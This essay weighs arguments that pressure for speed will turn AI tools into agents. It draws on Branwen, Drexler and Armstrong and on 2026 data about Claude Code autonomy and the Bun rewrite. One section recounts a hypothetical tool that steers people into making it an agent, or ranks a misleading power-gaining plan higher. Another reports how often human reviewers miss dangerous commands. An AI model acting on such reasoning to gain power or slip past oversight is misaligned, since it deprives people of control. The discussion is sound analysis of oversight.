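Suppose a system takes one minute to carry out a step and a person takes ten minutes to approve it. Each step then takes 11 minutes, so removing approval makes the work eleven times faster. A task of 100 steps would take 1 hour 40 minutes instead of more than 18 hours. If the system takes *s* minutes per step and the person takes *h*, removing approval speeds up the work by a factor of

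(*s* + *h*) / *s* = 1 + *h*/*s*

The speedup from removing approval grows as the system improves. If the system becomes ten times faster, a step with approval still takes 10.1 minutes, so the work speeds up by only about 9%. Removing approval would then make the work 101 times faster. Running more copies hardly helps, because one person can approve at most six steps an hour, and a single copy at the original speed already completes about 5.5.

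Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the slowest part takes up more of the total time. Branwen applies this to high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, even an infinitely fast program could only double the speed.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. The human players now mostly prepare openings.

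Branwen expects regulation and fear of rare disasters to slow the move to agents, but not to remove the pressure to make it. Chess and trading are favourable examples, though, because the results are soon clear. When a bad decision takes years to show, a person's approval may be the only check available, so treating it only as a delay leaves out most of its value.

### Learning by acting

Branwen's argument about intelligence starts from the fact that some data are much more informative than others. Suppose a battery material fails above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees. A system given test results at random temperatures needs roughly 1,000 of them to locate the threshold to within about a degree. A system that chooses its own tests can start at 500, then try 250 or 750 depending on the result. Each test halves the range, so ten are enough.

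In this idealised problem, choosing which tests to run cuts the number required from roughly 1/ε to roughly log₂(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error as a fraction of the range. For more ordinary experiments, Branwen mentions gains of 50% or more.

Some skills are nearly impossible to learn from data someone else collected at random. Random movements of a robot arm almost never grip an object, so a record of them would contain hardly any successes. An agent can instead repeat its best attempt with small changes. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves in Go, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Chai and Railton add that the later AlphaZero got better as its developers removed human input.

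But a system may need to act only while it is learning. After training AlphaZero, its developers could have had it recommend moves to a person. Branwen's argument is stronger for research, where the work itself is finding out something new. A person could easily approve all ten battery tests, but approval would again become a bottleneck in a project with thousands of tests.

Branwen also uses "action" very broadly, to include a network giving more weight to some words than others and a training program setting how far to adjust a parameter. These actions improve results, but a system can take them without pursuing a goal in the world.

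Branwen also offers a "trivial proof" that an agent can match any tool, since the agent can always choose to only answer questions. This holds for an ideal agent, but a real one has to learn when not to act, as Branwen acknowledges, and it may do damage while learning.

Language models fit this half of the argument only partly. They acquired most of their breadth from a fixed collection of text, without acting on anything. Developers have since added reinforcement learning, tools, and software that lets a model take many steps in a row. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider these additions part of standard practice and think that scaling up next-word prediction alone would not produce human-level general AI.

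### Could a tool recommend its own promotion?

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines someone asking a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which could do a great deal if it were free to act. So for almost any goal, the best plan might be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This needn't be explicit in the plan. The plan might just lead people to consult the tool so often, and follow its advice so faithfully, that the tool was in effect acting through them.

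A commenter objected that a system able to plan its own conversion into an agent must already be an agent. Armstrong replied that the system could only be ranking plans, with "use this piece of software as an agent" at the top. This is a fair answer, because a system can rank a plan without carrying it out.

Even so, the argument assumes much of what it sets out to show. The agent plan ranks first only if an agent would do the job better, which is Branwen's conclusion. The argument also requires the system to evaluate plans that change the system itself, whereas Google Maps only evaluates routes. Armstrong says the tool would be "motivated" to have people make it an agent, but any such motive would have to come from how its builders score plans.

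In a reply to another commenter, Armstrong compares two plans that would both give the AI more power. One is described honestly, while the other is presented as a way to give everyone "a hug and a pony". People would block the honest plan, so a system that ranks plans by their chance of success would rank the misleading one higher, even without any intention to deceive. Drexler's rule of scoring advice as if the client will follow it would prevent this.

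The commenters also argued that a tool with a finite task would have no reason to create an agent that carries on afterwards. Armstrong answered that a request for a single plan can still produce a plan for an unbounded agent. The commenters seem right about narrow systems, and Armstrong seems right mainly about broad ones. A request for directions is easy to bound when the software knows only about roads, but harder when it can consider any means to an end.

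In practice, builders don't need a tool to suggest this. They can see for themselves how much time approval takes.

### What people can keep for themselves

Drexler accepts that the need for speed will push people to let AI directly control some actions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares, which he calls tactical decisions. Strategic decisions are less urgent, involve higher stakes and often have no agreed measure of success. An AI that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy allows for a very fast response.

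In the approval example, this might delay the work only a little. If a person spends an hour checking a plan for the 100-step task and then lets the system carry it out, the job takes 2 hours 40 minutes. That is almost seven times as fast as approving every step and only an hour slower than having no approval. Drexler adds that the hour isn't wasted, because finding out what people want is part of designing anything for them.

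Drexler also doubts that competition creates much demand for self-directed agents. Customers pay for a car journey or a proof, and a system with aims beyond the job would add risk without improving either. He expects people to build such agents anyway unless someone prevents it, largely out of curiosity and long-standing ambition. His argument against demand for systems with their own goals is convincing, but companies still face plenty of commercial pressure to build systems that plan, persist and act without approval.

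It may also be hard to keep tactics separate from strategy, because thousands of small choices can commit a project to a direction that nobody approved. Branwen points out that people who rely on a system lose the skill to check it, like drivers who follow their satnav. An executive who only chooses from a list of options might eventually be unable to tell a good option from a bad one.

### How much autonomy do users grant?

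Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in.

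The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, although a typical turn still took about 45 seconds. The increase was steady and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, trust and habit, as well as the models' abilities, limited how much agency these systems had.

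Among business customers using the models through their own software, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. This fits the argument that human approval becomes a bottleneck, since approving every step is less practical when there are more steps. The figures come from one company, which used Claude to classify the actions, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. Code is unusually easy to test, so people may come to trust agents more slowly in law or medicine.

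In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on most Claude Code subscriptions so that users are no longer asked to approve each action. An automated check now blocks actions that look dangerous. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of requests for individual actions but rejecting 39% of the plans Claude proposed. This is close to the division Drexler expected, in which people pay attention to the plan and approve the steps with little scrutiny.

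Most of those steps were probably harmless, but an experiment suggests that people weren't checking them carefully. The company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check would have caught it 89% of the time. After 50 or more requests, the testers' rate fell to about 5%. They weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to care. Branwen's worry about people becoming rubber stamps still looks justified, but commands can be checked automatically even without a person's approval.

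The gain in output was much smaller than elevenfold. Business users of the automatic mode completed about 25% more code changes. If they were otherwise like the other users, approvals had been taking about a fifth of the time. But keener or more skilled users may have adopted the new mode sooner, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

A much larger saving came from a project that would hardly have been possible with step-by-step approval. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at once and translated the program's 535,496 lines of code in 11 days for about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, and says his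 team would never have spent that long on it.

The copies of Claude saved 6,502 sets of changes. If Sumner had spent ten minutes approving each one, he would have needed about 27 forty-hour weeks. Instead, at least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong.

Sumner kept the decisions that Drexler would call strategic. He chose to translate everything at once and to keep the original structure. He spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. When the agents began undoing one another's work, he had Claude change their instructions. He usually dealt with faults by correcting the process rather than the code. He checked that the tests were really running before he decided to accept the new version.

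The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that translating the code to Rust took about two days. None of the code worked at that point, and most of the remaining time went into getting it to run and pass its tests. The new version introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has since fixed.

Bun was unusually well suited to delegation because the old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and an existing set of tests made more than a million checks. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. The project is still strong evidence that delegation can be worthwhile, but it is weaker evidence for work where nobody can define success in advance.

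### Does the pressure depend on breadth?

Genewein and colleagues accept that even superhuman ability could in theory exist without agency. A system might only answer questions, aim only at short-term results, or follow a design such as Scientist AI. But they expect the most influential systems to be autonomous agents, because human feedback is slow and expensive both in training and in use. This is a forecast, but the coding data are consistent with it. Genewein and colleagues also warn that agents that receive fewer corrections rely more on their internal objectives, so reducing human approval could make any unintended goals more dangerous.

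Builders have the same reasons to let narrow systems act without approval. Trading programs and missile guidance already do, and a driverless car has to avoid a collision before anyone could approve the manoeuvre. The pressure to remove approval is strong wherever it takes much longer than the action and mistakes are tolerable or easy to catch.

Breadth determines how much of a job a system can do. Suppose a project has 100 steps, each of which takes a person 30 minutes. The system takes one minute per step and approval takes ten minutes, as before.

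| Steps the system can do | Total time with approval | Total time without approval | Speed-up from removing approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,810 minutes | 2,710 minutes | 1.04 times |
| 50 | 2,050 minutes | 1,550 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 90 | 1,290 minutes | 390 minutes | 3.3 times |
| 100 | 1,100 minutes | 100 minutes | 11 times |

When the system can do only ten of the 100 steps, people are busy with the other 90, and approval hardly affects the total time. When it can do all of them, approval takes up most of the time. A trading program already covers every step of its narrow job, which is why traders stopped approving each order long before language models existed. A company running a varied research project gains much less from removing approval until it has a system broad enough to do nearly all the work.
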